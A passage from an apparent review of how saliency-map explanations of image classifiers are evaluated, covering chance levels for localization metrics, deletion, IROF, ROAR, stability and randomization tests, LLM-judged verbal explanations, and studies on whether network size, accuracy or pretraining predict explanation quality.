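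Dual-Polarity Precision has two chance levels. If a map has positive and negative values scattered at random, about $|M|/n$ of the positive value falls inside the mask and about $1 - |M|/n$ of the negative value falls outside, and the average of the two is 0.5. A uniform positive map has no negative values, so the second fraction is zero and the score is

$$\mathrm{DPP} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|M|}{n} + 0\right) = \frac{|M|}{2n}$$

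This is half the mask's share of the image. Cedro and Chlebus instead give 0 as the baseline for explainers that produce only positive values, such as Grad-CAM. But a map scores 0 only if it puts nothing at all inside the mask, which is worse than chance. The difference matters for their results, which cover 11 networks on each of three datasets:

| Images | Chance level, rank accuracy | Grad-CAM, rank accuracy | Chance level, Dual-Polarity Precision | Grad-CAM, Dual-Polarity Precision |
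|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195–0.349 | 0.091 | 0.097–0.149 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.313–0.458 | 0.149 | 0.155–0.225 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009–0.024 | 0.007 | 0.007–0.010 |

The chance levels are approximate because they use the average mask size across each whole dataset, not just the images that Cedro and Chlebus scored. On the photographs of cats and dogs, Grad-CAM's Dual-Polarity Precision ranges from 0.155 for the worst network to 0.225 for the best, compared with 0.149 for a uniform map. Cedro and Chlebus describe Grad-CAM as clearly above the baseline here, which is true of the best network, but the worst is barely above it.

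They take the near-zero scores on the collapsed-lung X-rays as a sign that the networks may rely on something outside the marked regions, but acknowledge that such small masks can lower the scores. A random map would also score near zero there. The highest rank accuracy they report on these X-rays is 0.033, for plain gradients on two of the networks. That is more than twice the chance level, and a better result relative to chance than the 0.195 at the bottom of the COVID-19 range.

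Comparing scores from different explainers requires the same care, because their chance levels differ. On all three datasets, Integrated Gradients gets a Dual-Polarity Precision between 0.495 and 0.504, which is far higher than any of the Grad-CAM scores but is at the chance level for signed maps. Most of the Grad-CAM scores are above Grad-CAM's own, lower chance level.

A random map is also a weak baseline. People tend to center pets in photographs, so a fixed blob in the middle of every image would probably beat chance without using the model. A developer can use this blob's score as a stricter baseline.

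### Faithfulness

Faithfulness metrics, which don't require a mask, compare the saliency map with the model's behaviour, usually by removing pixels in order of importance and recording the output.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two best-known versions. For the deletion area, a program replaces the most important pixels step by step with a neutral colour and averages the probability of the label over all steps. For the insertion area, it starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. With $x^{(t)}$ for the image after step $t$ of $T$, and $f_c$ for the probability that the model gives to the label, both areas have the same form:

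$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{T+1} \sum_{t=0}^{T} f_c\big(x^{(t)}\big)$$

A good map has a small deletion area, because the probability collapses early, and a large insertion area, because it recovers early.

Neither area measures whether the evidence is appropriate. If classifier B from the first section relies on the letter at the border of the X-ray, a map that highlights the letter will get an excellent deletion score. The deletion score is therefore useful in combination with localization. If a map lies outside the mask but has a good deletion score, the hospital has reason to suspect the model, whereas if both scores are bad, the map may be wrong about what the model uses.

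The inference is weaker than it seems, because the altered images are unlike those the model learned from. Raatikainen and Rahtu object to removal tests for this reason, and the black patch that made a network more confident about an aerial image of a field is an example of the problem. A faithful map could get a poor deletion score because the model reacts oddly to the patches.

Repeated evidence causes a different problem. In another aerial image from Klotz and colleagues, a program removed the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. With 10% of the image removed, the network still gave "agricultural land" a probability of 0.98, and with 50% removed it gave 0.64. One part of a field looks much like another, so the network doesn't need any particular part, and even an accurate map gets a bad score. Klotz and colleagues suggest removing the least important pixels first, which gives more balanced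 results between large and small classes. They also criticize a metric called Faithfulness Estimate, which correlates the importance of groups of pixels with the drop in output when they are removed. If removing a few pixels barely changes the output, the correlation can be meaningless.

The deletion area also depends on the model's initial confidence. Suppose one model's probability falls from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0 in two steps, and another's from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0. Both lose the same share of their initial confidence at each step, but their deletion areas are 0.5 and 0.3, so the less confident model looks better. This may partly explain why VGG-16 beat the more accurate ResNet-50 on deletion in the benchmark of Petsiuk and colleagues.

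IROF, short for Iterative Removal of Features, corrects for this by dividing by the starting value. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, proposed it as a test cheap enough for groups with little computing power. A program first divides the image into segments of similar pixels and ranks them by the average value of the map in each. It then removes the segments in that order. With $x^{(l)}$ for the image after the removal of $l$ of the $L$ segments, the score for one image is the area above the curve, roughly

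$$\mathrm{IROF} = 1 - \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{f_c\big(x^{(l)}\big)}{f_c(x)}$$

Both models in the example above get 0.75. Higher scores are better, as *Relational Local Explanations* (2022) confirms. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) also defines the score by the area over the curve. Klotz and colleagues also describe higher scores as better, but their printed formula gives the area under the curve, for which lower values are better. Comparing published IROF scores therefore requires checking which area each paper used.

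Using segments also changes what the metric measures. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing one of them rarely matters. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), which uses about 100 segments per image, explains that an explainer can do well on one test and badly on the other. An explainer that finds the few pixels whose removal disturbs the network most will do well on deletion, but one that finds the important regions may do better on IROF. Dividing by the starting value doesn't make IROF scores fully comparable between models, because two models can react differently to the same blank segments.

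The retraining test ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with the unfamiliar images directly. It starts by blanking out the most important fraction $t$ of the pixels in every training and test image. A new network then learns from the altered training images, and the result is its accuracy on the altered test images:

$$\mathrm{ROAR}(t) = \text{test accuracy of a network retrained without the top fraction } t \text{ of pixels}$$

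The new network was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so their unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy. If blanking out the pixels the map marks as important lowers accuracy more than blanking out the same number of random pixels, the marked pixels carry information about the label.

ROAR is a poor test for choosing between models, because it scores a retrained network rather than one of the candidates. Suppose again that classifier B relies on the letter at the border, and that the map correctly highlights it. Once the letters are removed, the new network can learn the signs of pneumonia in the lungs and stay accurate. Under ROAR, this means that the map failed to find anything important, although it was right about B. The test also takes a lot of computation, since five explainers, five fractions and two candidate models would require 50 rounds of training.

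### Stability and complexity

If an X-ray changes so slightly that the model's output stays the same, the explanation should stay nearly the same too. Klotz and colleagues use two metrics for this. With $\Phi(x)$ for the map of image $x$ and $\delta$ for a small random change, average sensitivity is the typical change in the map relative to the size of the image, and the local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image:

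$$\mathrm{AS} = \operatorname*{avg}_{\delta} \frac{\lVert \Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x) \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{LLE} = \max_{\delta} \frac{\lVert \Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x) \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

Low scores mean that the maps are stable, but the scores also depend on the maps' scale. Doubling every value in a map doubles both metrics, although the heatmap looks the same, so a developer has to bring all maps to a common scale first. The noise should also be a kind that the camera or scanner produces. Radar images, for example, have speckle that grows with the signal. Unrealistic noise makes the model itself unreliable, and it is then unclear what an unstable map means.

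Raatikainen and Rahtu avoid the scale problem by comparing ranks. They crop an image, enlarge the crop to the original size and compute its map. They then crop the map of the original image in the same way and calculate the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the pixels:

$$\text{stability} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\tau(\Phi(x)),\, \Phi(\tau(x))\big)$$

Here $\tau$ stands for cropping and enlarging, and high scores are good. Another test compares the maps of consecutive frames in short videos that zoom slowly into a picture. A map may legitimately change, though, if the crop removes something the model was using.

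No stability metric can show that a map is correct. The fixed blob in the middle of every image is perfectly stable.

Complexity metrics measure how few pixels the map singles out, on the assumption that people understand a simple map more easily. One is the entropy of the map. With $p_i$ for the share of the map's total absolute value that falls on pixel $i$,

$$\mathrm{CO} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

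The entropy is zero if a single pixel has all the value, and it is highest, at $\ln n$, if all $n$ pixels have the same value. In the 16-pixel example the maximum is 2.77. Map A has an entropy of 1.53 and map B of 2.65, so A is much simpler. A second metric, sparseness, is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. A high value means a simple map, and A scores 0.77 and B 0.25.

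Making an explanation simpler can make it less accurate. Klotz and colleagues compare two maps for an image that is almost entirely forest. One highlights the forest evenly and has a sparseness of 0.08. The other, which they consider misleading, concentrates on a small patch and has a sparseness of 0.47. If the evidence is a small lesion, however, a map can be sparse without leaving any of it out. Complexity scores can therefore be compared between models only on the same images, and even then low entropy is an advantage only if the map is faithful.

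### Randomization tests

A randomization test checks whether an explanation changes when the model's learned weights are scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the explanation maps before and after. In a companion test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize its training images, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps hardly change in either test, they can't explain what the network has learned.

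Cedro and Chlebus use a version that gives a number. They reset the weights in ten randomly chosen layers, compute the correlation $r$ between the old and the new map, and define

$$\text{degradation} = 1 - |r|$$

A degradation near 0 means that the map barely responded to the change. On ResNet-101, degradation was 0.575 with Grad-CAM, so the old and new maps still had a correlation of about 0.4, and 0.934 with Feature Permutation. The test used 32 photographs of cats and dogs for each of three training runs. Comparing degradation between models is difficult because ten layers are a much larger share of a ResNet-18 than of a ResNet-101.

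Another version measures how much more disordered the map becomes when all the weights are random. Klotz and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{MPRT} = \frac{\xi(\Phi(x, f_R)) - \xi(\Phi(x, f))}{\xi(\Phi(x, f))}$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $f_R$ is the same model with random weights, and $\xi$ is a measure of entropy. A related test leaves the weights alone and compares the maps for two different labels on the same image. Guided Backpropagation, whose maps are nearly identical for different classes, would fail it. But two labels can also share evidence, so similar maps aren't always a fault.

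Fresz and colleagues say that failing such a check reveals a problem with an explainer, but passing is not enough to justify trusting it. For example, an explainer that returned new random noise every time would get a degradation near 1. The tests also mainly evaluate explainers rather than classifiers. If the maps for classifier B pass, the hospital learns that they depend on B's weights, but it still has to find out whether B uses the lungs or the border.

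Cedro and Chlebus also shuffled the pixels of the input images, leaving nothing recognizable. Most maps changed only slightly by their measure, and for the two Vision Transformers the change in the Grad-CAM maps rounded to 0.000. Scale may explain some of this, because they measured the plain distance between the maps, which is small whenever the maps' values are small.

### Testing the metrics

The metrics themselves need testing, since nobody knows the true explanation against which to check them. Fresz and colleagues borrow a method from psychology, where researchers also have to evaluate tests for things that they cannot observe directly. They treat each image as a rater that ranks several explainers by their scores, and calculate how far the raters agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

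$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and an alpha near 0 means the rankings look random.

A hospital could do the same with candidate models in place of explainers. If model A scores higher than model B on average but lower on almost half of the X-rays, the average is a weak reason to choose A. A high alpha would make the ranking more likely to hold for new X-rays from the same source, but a metric can rank models consistently without measuring what the hospital cares about.

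### Explanations in words

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can classify a picture and then explain the answer in words. These explanations have no heatmap to compare with a mask, so researchers need other metrics. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had another language model grade the explanations.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout on pictures of everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets. In each trial, a model received one or five labelled examples of each of two to four classes, followed by a new picture to classify. The weights stayed fixed, so anything a model learned about the task came from the prompt. The trials were repeated under five conditions. In the first, the model gave only a label. In the other four, it also had to write a short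 explanation, a list of visible features, a set of if-then rules, or statements in a formal logic.

Average accuracy fell at every step, from 93.8% with only a label to 90.1% with formal logic. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone. However, most of the drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average of the other three models fell by less than one percentage point, and LLaMA 4 Scout was slightly more accurate with formal logic than with only a label. Asking a model for an explanation can change its predictions, while computing a heatmap for a finished classifier does not.

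The judge was gpt-5-thinking-mini, a version of GPT-5. It received the new picture, the possible labels, the model's answer and explanation, and a description of the format the model was supposed to follow. It gave nine grades from 1 to 5 according to written rules. For example, an explanation gets a 5 for freedom from hallucination if everything it mentions is in the picture, and a 4 if it mentions one thing that isn't. The judge's instructions were to grade the explanation regardless of whether the label was correct.

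To check the judge, three researchers graded a sample of 192 explanations by the same rules, with two of them grading each one. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the judge's grades and the average human grade, where 1 would mean that both put the explanations in the same order:

| Metric | What a high grade means | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Textual groundedness | mentions everything relevant in the picture | 0.74 |
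| Comprehensibility | a non-expert can follow it | 0.73 |
| Instruction following | keeps to the requested format | 0.73 |
| Local discriminativeness | names features that separate the label from the alternatives | 0.66 |
| Logical coherence | the steps form a valid argument | 0.62 |
| Specificity | gives precise details | 0.61 |
| Conciseness | contains nothing unnecessary | 0.50 |
| Hallucination-free | mentions only what is visible | 0.38 |
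| Concept counting | gets numbers right, such as the number of petals | 0.23 |

The low figures for conciseness and hallucination are partly due to almost all explanations getting grades near 5, which leaves little variation to rank. Concept counting has a deeper problem. When the researchers had a Qwen model grade the same explanations, its counting grades had a correlation of only 0.17 with those of the GPT-5 judge, so the two models apparently counted different things. Freedom from hallucination may well be the most important of the nine in a safety-sensitive use, but its automatic grades are among the least supported.

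Local discriminativeness correlated most consistently with accuracy, at between 0.30 and 0.35 for ordinary explanations, feature lists and rules, and 0.21 for formal logic. The judge could have produced part of this correlation. It was given both the picture and the label, and a strong model can recognize a wrongly labelled flower. It would then have trouble finding features in the picture that support the wrong label, even if it followed the instruction to ignore correctness.

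None of the nine metrics measures faithfulness, because the judge compares the text with the picture, not with what the model computed. Textual groundedness gives the highest grade to an explanation that lists everything relevant in the picture, whether or not the model used it. A model could recognize a flower by the leaves in the background, describe the petals correctly and still get the highest grade. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite research in which the reasoning that language models write down does not reliably match their internal computation. To test whether a model used the petals, a developer would have to edit the petals in the picture and see whether the answer changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers on X-rays.

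## Do larger or more accurate models give better explanations?

Scoring a model's explanations requires expert masks and a lot of computation. Developers could avoid this work if a model's size or accuracy predicted the quality of its explanations. Larger networks can learn more complex features, so their heatmaps might follow a diseased area more closely. Cedro and Chlebus designed their study to test this assumption.

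Cedro and Chlebus trained 11 networks, all of them ResNets, DenseNets or Vision Transformers. ResNets and DenseNets are convolutional networks whose names give the number of layers. Seven of these were trained from scratch and have between 6.9 million and 42.5 million weights. The other four networks started from pretrained weights, which had already been trained on a larger collection of images. These were a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and two Vision Transformers, ViT-B/16 with 85.5 million weights and ViT-L/16 with 302.8 million. Each network learned one yes-or-no task for each of the three sets of images, with three random seeds per task, which made 99 training runs. Cedro and Chlebus scored the maps of 200 test images from each run.

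### Network size

The DenseNets' rank accuracies on the COVID-19 X-rays show how little size predicts:

| Explainer | DenseNet-121 (6.9 million weights) | DenseNet-169 (12.5 million) | DenseNet-201 (18.1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.283 | 0.296 | 0.265 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.210 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.209 | 0.223 | 0.206 |
| Feature Permutation | 0.336 | 0.377 | 0.344 |
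| Grad-CAM | 0.221 | 0.285 | 0.323 |

With Grad-CAM, the scores rise steadily with network size. With the other four explainers, the middle network is best, and the largest is worst with three of those four.

Cedro and Chlebus tested whether network size affected explanation quality within each family. They ran 90 tests, covering three families, five explainers, two metrics and three sets of images, and corrected the p-values for multiple comparisons. They found no significant difference in 48 tests. In the other 42, the largest network did best 11 times, and a smaller one matched or beat it 31 times.

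The 31 cases are weak evidence that larger networks explain worse, because a family has only one largest member and often several smaller ones. If size had no effect on the order, the largest network would come first in about a quarter of the 19 significant ResNet tests, a third of the 13 DenseNet tests and half of the 10 Transformer tests, or about 14 of the 42 in total. It came first in 11, which is close to that number. The tests share images and networks, so this is only a rough check, but it supports the conclusion that size doesn't reliably predict these scores in either direction.

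Some of the statistically significant differences also mean very little. On the COVID-19 X-rays, the largest network came first in eight tests. Six of these used Dual-Polarity Precision on maps with positive and negative values, and every network in those six scored between 0.495 and 0.503, which is about the chance level of 0.5. With Integrated Gradients, for example, ViT-L/16 scored significantly higher than ViT-B/16, at 0.498 compared with 0.495.

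The effects were mostly negligible to small by the usual conventions. For ResNets and DenseNets, η², which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that network size accounts for, never exceeded 0.05. For pairs of networks, the measure was Cliff's delta. It compares every score of one network with every score of the other, and is the share of comparisons in which the first network's score is better minus the share in which it is worse. In the Transformer example, it was 0.16 in favour of the larger network.

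Such small effects also weaken the case for choosing a model by its explanation score. If two sizes of the same network differ so little that it takes 600 images to detect the difference, a hospital gains little by choosing the higher-scoring one. The statistics may also overstate how certain the ranking is, because those 600 scores come from only three training runs per network, and a fourth run could differ from all of them. For DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM, the average score of 0.221 had a reported standard deviation of 0.05, half the gap between this network and DenseNet-201.

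This argument is limited because the 90 tests compared only networks within a family. A developer might also choose between families, or between pretrained and untrained starting points, where the gaps can be wider.

The results give developers a reason not to choose a larger model in the hope of better heatmaps. On the collapsed-lung X-rays, ViT-L/16 took about ten times as long to train as ResNet-18 and had a lower ROC AUC (0.80 against 0.86). However, the datasets are small, with 4,369 to 12,047 images, and Cedro and Chlebus used largely the same training settings for every architecture. They suggest trying longer training and settings adapted to each architecture before generalizing.

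### Accuracy

The networks perform too similarly on the COVID-19 X-rays to show whether more accurate networks give better explanations. The cat and dog photographs are more useful because one network, the DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays, did much worse than the rest. It failed to converge and reached a ROC AUC of only 0.85, while the ViT-L/16 Transformer reached 1.00. Yet the DenseNet's rank accuracy was higher than the Transformer's with three explainers and equal with a fourth. With Grad-CAM, the DenseNet scored 0.357 and the Transformer 0.315.

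On the same photographs, the ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs had both a ROC AUC of 1.00 and the highest rank accuracy with all five explainers, which is one example in favour of choosing by accuracy. Jia and colleagues found a positive correlation between accuracy and explanation quality, but a correlation across many models allows exceptions as large as this DenseNet. It also doesn't help choose between equally accurate models.

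### Pretraining

Cedro and Chlebus ran 60 tests comparing pretrained networks with the same architectures trained from scratch. The pretrained networks were a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs, and a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They found 30 significant differences. The pretrained network was better in 15, and the one trained from scratch did at least as well in the other 15.

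This even split combines different results for the two architectures. The pretrained ResNet-50 scored better than the one trained from scratch in eight of the 12 significant comparisons, including all four on the cats and dogs. With Grad-CAM, pretraining raised its rank accuracy on those photographs from 0.373 to 0.458. The pretrained DenseNet never converged on the COVID-19 X-rays or the photographs, so its 14 significant comparisons there provide little evidence about pretraining. It did converge on the collapsed-lung X-rays, where the DenseNet trained from scratch scored better in all four significant comparisons.

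That last result is surprising, because a network already trained on 224,316 chest X-rays should have an advantage on more of them. Both DenseNets had a ROC AUC of 0.86, but with plain gradients the rank accuracy was 0.033 for the one trained from scratch and 0.014 for the pretrained one, which is what a random map would get.

Pretraining had a clearer effect in the randomization test, which Cedro and Chlebus score by degradation, from 0 for unchanged maps to 1 for uncorrelated ones:

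| Explainer | ResNet-50 from scratch | ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.848 | 0.998 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.713 | 0.994 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.801 | 0.996 |
| Feature Permutation | 0.857 | 0.986 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.593 | 0.904 |

Both networks have the same layers, so this comparison is fair. The pretrained network's maps depend more on its learned weights, but they don't necessarily fall on the right region. On the COVID-19 X-rays, for example, pretraining lowered the ResNet-50's rank accuracy with plain gradients from 0.288 to 0.247.

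Model size had no such consistent effect on degradation. Degradation was higher for ResNet-101 than for ResNet-18 with every explainer except Grad-CAM, and higher for DenseNet-201 than for DenseNet-121 with all five explainers. The smaller Transformer had higher degradation than the larger one with four explainers, and almost the same degradation with Integrated Gradients.

When Cedro and Chlebus shuffled the pixels of the input, the pretrained ResNet-50's maps also changed more than those of the network trained from scratch. With plain gradients, the distance between the old and new maps was 0.082 for the pretrained network and 0.003 for the other. Cedro and Chlebus interpret this as greater sensitivity to the image's structure. But the distance depends on the maps' scale, so the pretrained network may just have larger gradients.

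### Near-zero scores on the collapsed-lung X-rays

On the collapsed-lung X-rays, the networks detected the condition reasonably well, with ROC AUCs between 0.77 and 0.87. But their rank accuracies were between 0.009 and 0.033, close to the 0.014 expected by chance with such small masks.

How bad the collapsed-lung scores look depends on how one corrects for chance:

| Images | Chance level | Highest rank accuracy | Multiple of chance | Share of the possible gain over chance |
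|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.377 | 2.1 | 24% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.458 | 1.5 | 23% |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.014 | 0.033 | 2.4 | 2% |

The last column shows the share of the possible gain over chance, calculated as the score minus chance, divided by one minus chance. The best collapsed-lung score is the highest of the three as a multiple of chance, but by far the lowest as a share of the possible gain. The best maps therefore contain some information about where the collapsed lung is, but about 97% of their top pixels are in the wrong place.

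Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the scores may be low because the models rely on something outside the marked area, or because the masks are too small for a fair score.

Grad-CAM has trouble matching a small mask partly because its maps are coarse. In a standard ResNet or DenseNet, the last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid for an image of this size, so each Grad-CAM cell covers 1,024 pixels, while the average marked area has only 709. But coarseness alone would not push the scores this low. If the marked area lay within a single cell and the map highlighted that cell, the top 709 pixels would all fall in the cell, and about 69% of them would be inside the mask. Even if the area were a thin strip running through five cells, a map that highlighted those five would score about 0.14, ten times the chance level. The Grad-CAM scores were between 0.009 and 0.024, so the maps mostly highlighted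 the wrong cells.

Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients tend to be noisy, though not coarse, since they give a separate value for each pixel. Even on the COVID-19 X-rays, where the masks are large, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.201 to 0.235, against a chance level of 0.181. Since it barely finds large areas, it can't be expected to find small ones, whatever the network relies on.

The choice of images may also lower the scores. Cedro and Chlebus drew the images at random from the test sets, and one of their published examples is a cat that the network misclassified. If a network misses a collapsed lung, there is no reason to expect its map to highlight it.

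Both the networks and the explainers probably contribute to the low scores, but the study doesn't show how much each does. A developer could learn more by scoring X-rays with large and small marked areas separately. If the scores stayed near chance for the large areas, small marked areas would not be a good explanation for the low scores. A more direct test would be to replace the marked area with healthy lung from another X-ray. If the output hardly changed, the network must have been relying on something else.

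### Learning from captions

The training task may matter more than model size. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) trained two copies of ViT-B/16, both starting from ImageNet weights, to recognize 200 bird species. They first trained one copy on the species labels and the other to produce captions such as "this bird has a red crown and a black beak", using the language model GPT-2 with most of its weights fixed. They then trained both copies on the species labels with the same settings.

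The copy that had learned from captions was slightly less accurate, at 84.7% against 85.7%. The study's other five measures all concern explanations. Three measure localization: the share of the map's value that falls on the background, the average value near 15 marked body parts relative to the rest of the bird, and the distance between the map and those parts. The other two measure faithfulness: a deletion area, and the same area with the least important patches removed first.

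Kibria and Lafond used two explainers made for Transformers. In each layer of a Transformer, an attention matrix records how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices through all $L$ layers:

$$R = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{Norm}\big(\bar A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

Here $\bar A^{(l)}$ is the average attention matrix of layer $l$, the identity matrix $I$ represents the information that each patch carries forward unchanged, and Norm rescales each row. The map is the row of $R$ for the summary from which the network predicts the species, and it is the same whichever species is being explained. The second explainer, gradient-weighted rollout, produces a separate map for each species because it weights the attention by its influence on that species' score.

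Caption training gave better results on all three localization metrics with both explainers. The share of the map on the background fell from 0.69 to 0.61 with gradient-weighted rollout and from 0.61 to 0.56 with attention rollout. In this experiment, the less accurate network localized better. The gain near the body parts isn't very surprising, since the captions name many of the same parts.

The bird captions never mention the background, so they may have taught the network to ignore it. Kibria and Lafond repeated the experiment on the cat and dog photographs, this time with 37 breeds and with captions that also described the surroundings. The background share still fell, from 0.53 to 0.48 and from 0.42 to 0.38, while accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.4%.

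The evidence that caption training makes maps more faithful is weaker than Kibria and Lafond suggest. On the birds, with gradient-weighted rollout, caption training lowered the deletion area from 0.176 to 0.133, which is an improvement. But it also lowered the other area, which should be high, from 0.772 to 0.705. They describe this second result as a slight advantage for ordinary training, although the two effects are about equally large. A network that is more easily disturbed by any missing patch would produce the same pattern without having more faithful maps. Subtracting the deletion area from the other area gives 0.595 after ordinary training and 0.572 after caption training, which slightly favours ordinary training. On the cats and dogs, the same subtraction favours caption training.

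Kibria and Lafond also trained the larger ViT-L/16 on the birds, to check that the effect of captions did not depend on size. It didn't. Their figures can also be used to compare the two sizes after ordinary training:

| Measure | Gradient-weighted rollout, ViT-B/16 → ViT-L/16 | Attention rollout, ViT-B/16 → ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Share on background (low is good) | 0.685 → 0.653 | 0.612 → 0.687 |
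| Emphasis on body parts (high is good) | 1.13 → 1.20 | 1.10 → 1.05 |
| Distance from body parts (low is good) | 0.148 → 0.136 | 0.142 → 0.165 |
| Deletion area (low is good) | 0.176 → 0.143 | 0.120 → 0.181 |
| Area with least important removed first (high is good) | 0.772 → 0.769 | 0.782 → 0.751 |

Whether the larger network, ViT-L/16, gives better explanations here depends on the explainer. On the same images, it is better on four of the five measures with gradient-weighted rollout but worse on all five with attention rollout. The ViT-L/16 results cover 2,882 images, the size of a single test set, so they probably come from one training run, and another run might give different results.

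### Size, accuracy and behaviour

A developer can avoid having to choose an explainer by testing how a model responds to altered images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) did this for 326 models that classify everyday photographs. They left out explanation quality because any measure of it depends on an explainer, which may work differently on different networks. Their nine measures are the number of weights and eight aspects of behaviour: accuracy, three kinds of robustness, how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, how evenly it performs across classes, object focus and shape bias.

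Object focus comes closest to what localization metrics try to capture. It compares a model's accuracy on two sets of photographs whose backgrounds have been replaced, one with backgrounds from the same class and the other with backgrounds from random classes:

$$\text{object focus} = 1 - (\text{accuracy}_{\text{same class}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random class}})$$

An object focus of 0.93 means that misleading backgrounds lower the model's accuracy by 7 percentage points. Shape bias is measured on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. It is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

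Hesse and colleagues found that models with more weights and models with higher accuracy tended to have a higher object focus. Larger models are often trained on more images, which could explain part of the correlation. For Transformers, however, the significant correlations were similar whether the models were trained on a smaller or larger collection of photographs, so the amount of data is probably not the only cause.

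Accuracy and reliance on the object can still come apart, as comparisons between matched groups of models show:

| Change in training or design | Models per group | Accuracy | Object focus | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained on more images | 14 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| Transformers trained on more images | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.42 |
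| Pretraining without labels, then training all layers | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| Pretraining without labels, then training only the last layer | 13 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Training on images altered to fool the model | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.29 → 0.72 |
| Models that match images with text | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.35 → 0.56 |
| B-cos networks | 12 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.90 | 0.27 → 0.27 |

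Object focus changed significantly at the 5% level only for B-cos networks and for models that were pretrained without labels and then had all their layers trained. B-cos networks are designed to be easier to interpret, but they relied more on the background than ordinary networks did. Models that match images with text lost 7 points of accuracy with no change in object focus.

Earlier research had found that the attention maps of Transformers pretrained without labels follow the outlines of objects closely. But when only the last layer received further training, these models had lower object focus than ordinary models, at 0.88 against 0.93. Hesse and colleagues conclude that attention maps may not be reliable explanations. This is also relevant to the results of Kibria and Lafond, whose explainers are both built on attention. Confirming that captions make a network rely less on the background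 would require changing the backgrounds of the bird photographs and testing whether its accuracy drops less.

The behavioural results are compatible with those of Cedro and Chlebus. Hesse and colleagues compared hundreds of models with very different accuracies, while Cedro and Chlebus compared a few sizes of the same design, most of them with nearly the same accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and object focus may help a developer rule out a weak model, but it doesn't help them choose between classifiers A and B, which have the same test score.

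The two approaches seem to disagree outright about Transformers. In 46 matched pairs of similar size, Hesse and colleagues found that Transformers and convolutional networks had the same average accuracy, but Transformers had slightly higher object focus (0.93 against 0.92). With Grad-CAM, however, the two Transformers that Cedro and Chlebus tested had the lowest rank accuracies of all 11 networks on the cat and dog images.

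The poor result for ViT-B/16 is probably due to the explainer, Grad-CAM. Its maps had only 31% of their value on the animal (twice their Dual-Polarity Precision of 0.155), barely more than a uniform map would have. For the same architecture and the same collection of photographs, the rollout maps of Kibria and Lafond had between 47% and 62% of their value on the animal. The comparison isn't exact, because their networks learned a harder task and used colour images, while Cedro and Chlebus converted everything to grey. But such a large gap suggests that Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, misses much of what a Transformer uses. Wang and Liu (2024), in *Analyzing the Quality Attributes of AI Vision Models in Open Repositories*, likewise note that the usefulness of an explanation depends on both the model and the explainer.

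Cedro and Chlebus recommend measuring explanation quality alongside accuracy, since neither model size nor accuracy can replace it. They did not test whether networks with better explanation scores are more reliable on images from another source, and they leave that for future work.

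## Does choosing by explanation quality lead to a better model?

Jia, Frank and colleagues (2021) tested this question on photographs of trees in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*. They chose some models by accuracy alone and others partly by explanation score, then compared the chosen models on new images.

They combined the two measures in a weighted score, a sum in which strength in one can make up for weakness in the other:

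$$\text{score}(f) = \alpha \cdot \text{accuracy}(f) + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{explanation score}(f)$$

The rule depends only on accuracy when $\alpha = 1$ and only on the explanation score when $\alpha = 0$. The explanation score was the pixelwise ROC AUC of maps from Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper version of Grad-CAM that Selvaraju and colleagues showed to online workers.

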